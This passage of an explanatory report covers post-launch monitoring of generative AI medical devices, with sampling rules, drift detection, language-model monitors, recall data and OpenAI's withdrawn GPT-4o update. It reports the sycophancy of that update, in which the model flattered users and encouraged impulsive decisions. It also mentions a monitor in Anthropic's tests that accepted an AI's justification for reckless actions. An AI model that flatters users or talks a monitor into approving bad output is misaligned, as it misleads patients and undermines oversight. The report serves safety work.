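Every rule involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. A service that investigates every dangerous reply will act soonest, but if each investigation means switching the system off for a week, it will do so needlessly about once a year, and its staff may stop taking alarms seriously. A larger sample shortens the delay but, with the same limit, causes more false alarms. With 1,000 replies a month, the chart would detect the rise in about a week, but false alarms would come about every seven months instead of every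 six years. Raising the limit as well could give the service both a shorter delay and fewer false alarms than with 100 replies.

A sensible rule also accounts for how severe an error is. A single reply that tells a patient having a heart attack to go back to bed is reason enough to look for the cause, regardless of the score.

### Drift that a monitor can and can't see

Clinicians have to review sampled replies, but a computer can check every message and reply for drift. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes this as detecting changes in both input and output. For inputs, the clinic might track the share of messages that mention pregnancy, arrive at night or are in Spanish. With 10,000 messages a month, a rise in any of these from 2% to 3% would be easy to detect. For outputs, it might track the length of replies and how often the system refuses or escalates.

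Such a change is a reason to look more closely, not proof of harm. If the system starts escalating 10% of messages instead of 20%, it may be sending doctors fewer trivial cases, or it may be failing to send them serious ones. Clinicians have to read some of the affected conversations to find out which.

The opposite problem, a system becoming dangerous without any visible drift, is harder to deal with. For instance, a new safety warning about a drug changes neither the patients' questions nor the system's answers. Outside changes can also make a system useless without making it inaccurate. At the 2024 meeting, Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health described a tool that looked for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It influenced 20% of clinical decisions at first, but became irrelevant as laboratory testing improved, and the hospital dropped it in 2020.

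Repeating the benchmark tests can catch outdated advice if somebody updates the answer key when the warning appears. Innolitics proposes running such tests every night. One model writes test cases resembling a particular site's patients, an automated process produces the correct answers, and software compares those answers with the device's replies. This is weaker evidence than a sample of real messages, because a model wrote the questions. If the automated answers come from a model that lacks the new warning, the answer key will contain the same dangerous dose as the device's reply, and the test will miss the error.

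### Monitors that are themselves models

Dale Webster of Google told the 2024 meeting that judging the quality of open-ended text requires people, which makes large-scale monitoring costly, slow and hard to automate. In its August paper, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the work. A language model can read every reply soon after it is sent, but the model's mistakes affect what the clinic learns.

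Suppose the service with 2,000 replies a month, two of them dangerous on average, adds a monitor that flags 70% of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones. The monitor will flag about 61 replies a month, nearly all of them safe. If clinicians read those 61 and 39 others chosen at random, the chance that they read at least one dangerous reply is about 76%, compared with about 10% if they read 100 random replies.

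The improvement applies only to errors that the monitor can detect. Suppose it never flags replies that leave out advice to seek urgent help. Clinicians can then find such replies only in the random sample of 39, which is about 2% of the unflagged replies. On average, about 50 of these errors will go out before one lands in the sample, compared with 20 when clinicians spent all their time on a random 5%. The monitor's reports can't show which kinds of error have become harder to find.

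To estimate the number of errors from the number of flags, the service needs to apply the same correction as for automated graders. The correction works only while the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay as measured. Those rates can change if the supplier updates the monitor's model or the device starts making different kinds of errors, so clinicians have to keep checking them by reading samples of both flagged and unflagged replies and planting known errors.

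A monitor may also accept the device's justification for a bad reply, as the monitor in Anthropic's tests did with reckless actions. A clinic's monitor should therefore check a reply against the patient's record and a trusted drug table, without reading that justification first.

### Adverse-event reports and recalls

When a device has no special monitoring plan, the FDA relies heavily on incident reports. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, while doctors and patients can choose to report problems. This system works best when a device visibly breaks and someone nearby knows what it should have done.

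Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the reports for AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of the 943 reports linked to a set of 823 devices. Many errors probably went unreported, since a missed finding on a scan looks the same as a scan with nothing to find, although it is also possible that most of the devices were very safe. They concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging the safety and effectiveness of AI devices. Its categories are better suited to malfunctions than to a model that runs normally but performs worse on a new group of patients.

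The reports that do arrive often lack the detail needed to judge whether AI contributed to the problem. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 of them. AI might have contributed in 108 (about a quarter), and another 148 (about a third) had too little information to judge.

When somebody does identify a fault in a medical device, it can lead to a recall, which may be a correction such as a software update and doesn't always take the device off the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) looked at 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

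Makers found and corrected many faults within a year, which could support accepting less certainty before launch in exchange for monitoring after it. But more testing before launch would have had the best chance of finding the faults that appear this early, and Lee and colleagues found that recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. The figures include only the faults that somebody noticed, so they can't show what share of all faults monitoring catches.

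None of this evidence comes from generative devices, which will probably be harder to monitor in this way. If a reply to the dizzy patient omits a warning, nothing has malfunctioned, and the patient doesn't know that anything is missing. Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, asked at the 2024 meeting for a structured way for patients to report errors in AI outputs. That would help with errors patients can recognise, such as a reply about the wrong drug. At the same meeting, Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham said that many cleared AI devices still lacked sufficient oversight in real use. Accepting less certainty before launch in exchange for monitoring afterwards would therefore rely on monitoring that is not yet routine even for simpler products.

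### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Outside medicine, one of the best-documented cases of a maker finding and reversing a fault after launch is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. At the time, GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI (2025) described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

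The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed the flattery and shared examples publicly. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

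That is much faster than any of the sampling rules above, but it depended on circumstances that the clinic lacks. Users could recognise the fault without expert knowledge, and it appeared in a large share of conversations with a very large number of people. OpenAI also had the old version ready and needed nobody else's permission to restore it. If one reply in 10,000 had contained a wrong dose, users would have had few examples to share, and most of those affected wouldn't have known.

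A monitor can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI thinks one cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A dashboard of user satisfaction might therefore have shown improvement while the model got worse. A clinic that judged its system by patients' ratings would run the same risk, because a patient with chest pain may be grateful for a reassuring reply.

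Quickly restoring the old model protected later users but did nothing for anyone who had already acted on the bad advice. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users volunteer to try new versions first. Most of these changes apply before a general release.

### When monitoring can replace certainty

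Monitoring can make up for uncertainty about a particular kind of failure when the harm is visible, appears soon, can be traced to the output that caused it, and can be undone, and when somebody can stop further outputs. A wrong appointment time usually meets all five. The patient turns up at the wrong time, the receptionist finds the message, the clinic books another visit, and an engineer switches the feature off.

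The sooner the harm appears, the fewer other patients receive the same kind of reply. If a new fault makes 1% of the clinic's 10,000 monthly replies dangerous, about 100 dangerous replies go out each month. If the first injury is discovered after two days and the clinic takes another day to stop the system, about ten will have gone out. If the harm takes six months to appear, as it might when reassuring replies delay cancer diagnoses, about 600 will have gone out by then.

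To trace the harm, the clinic has to keep each reply together with the version of the system, the instructions and the patient data that produced it, and connect these records with what happened to the patient. Otherwise it can't distinguish a fall at home caused by the system's advice from any other fall. The records also let the clinic find and phone everyone else who received similar advice, which may prevent some of the harm.

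Reversibility matters most for the first patients affected by a failure, because monitoring can't protect them. A wrong insulin dose can meet every other condition for relying on monitoring, since low blood sugar appears within hours and the log records the cause, but the dose can kill the patient. For irreversible failures like this, the maker needs strong evidence before launch or a fixed limit that prevents them. The maker can leave clumsy explanations and wrong appointment times to monitoring. Deciding whether to rely on monitoring therefore makes more sense for each kind of failure than for a whole product.

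A gradual launch can reduce the number of people exposed while the maker is still uncertain. At the 2024 meeting, Steven Posnack suggested a "prescale" phase between premarket testing and national release, in which a maker would test a device at limited scale under controlled conditions. During this phase, doctors could read every reply shortly after it went out. Even if they noticed only 30% of the dangerous replies they read, they would find the first after about three dangerous replies on average, compared with 67 if they read a 5% sample.

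Stopping the system also requires something to replace it. If the clinic sends 10,000 replies a month, it would need about ten doctors, each handling fifty messages every working day. If it has moved those doctors to other work, it will find it hard to act on an alarm and may keep the system running while it investigates.
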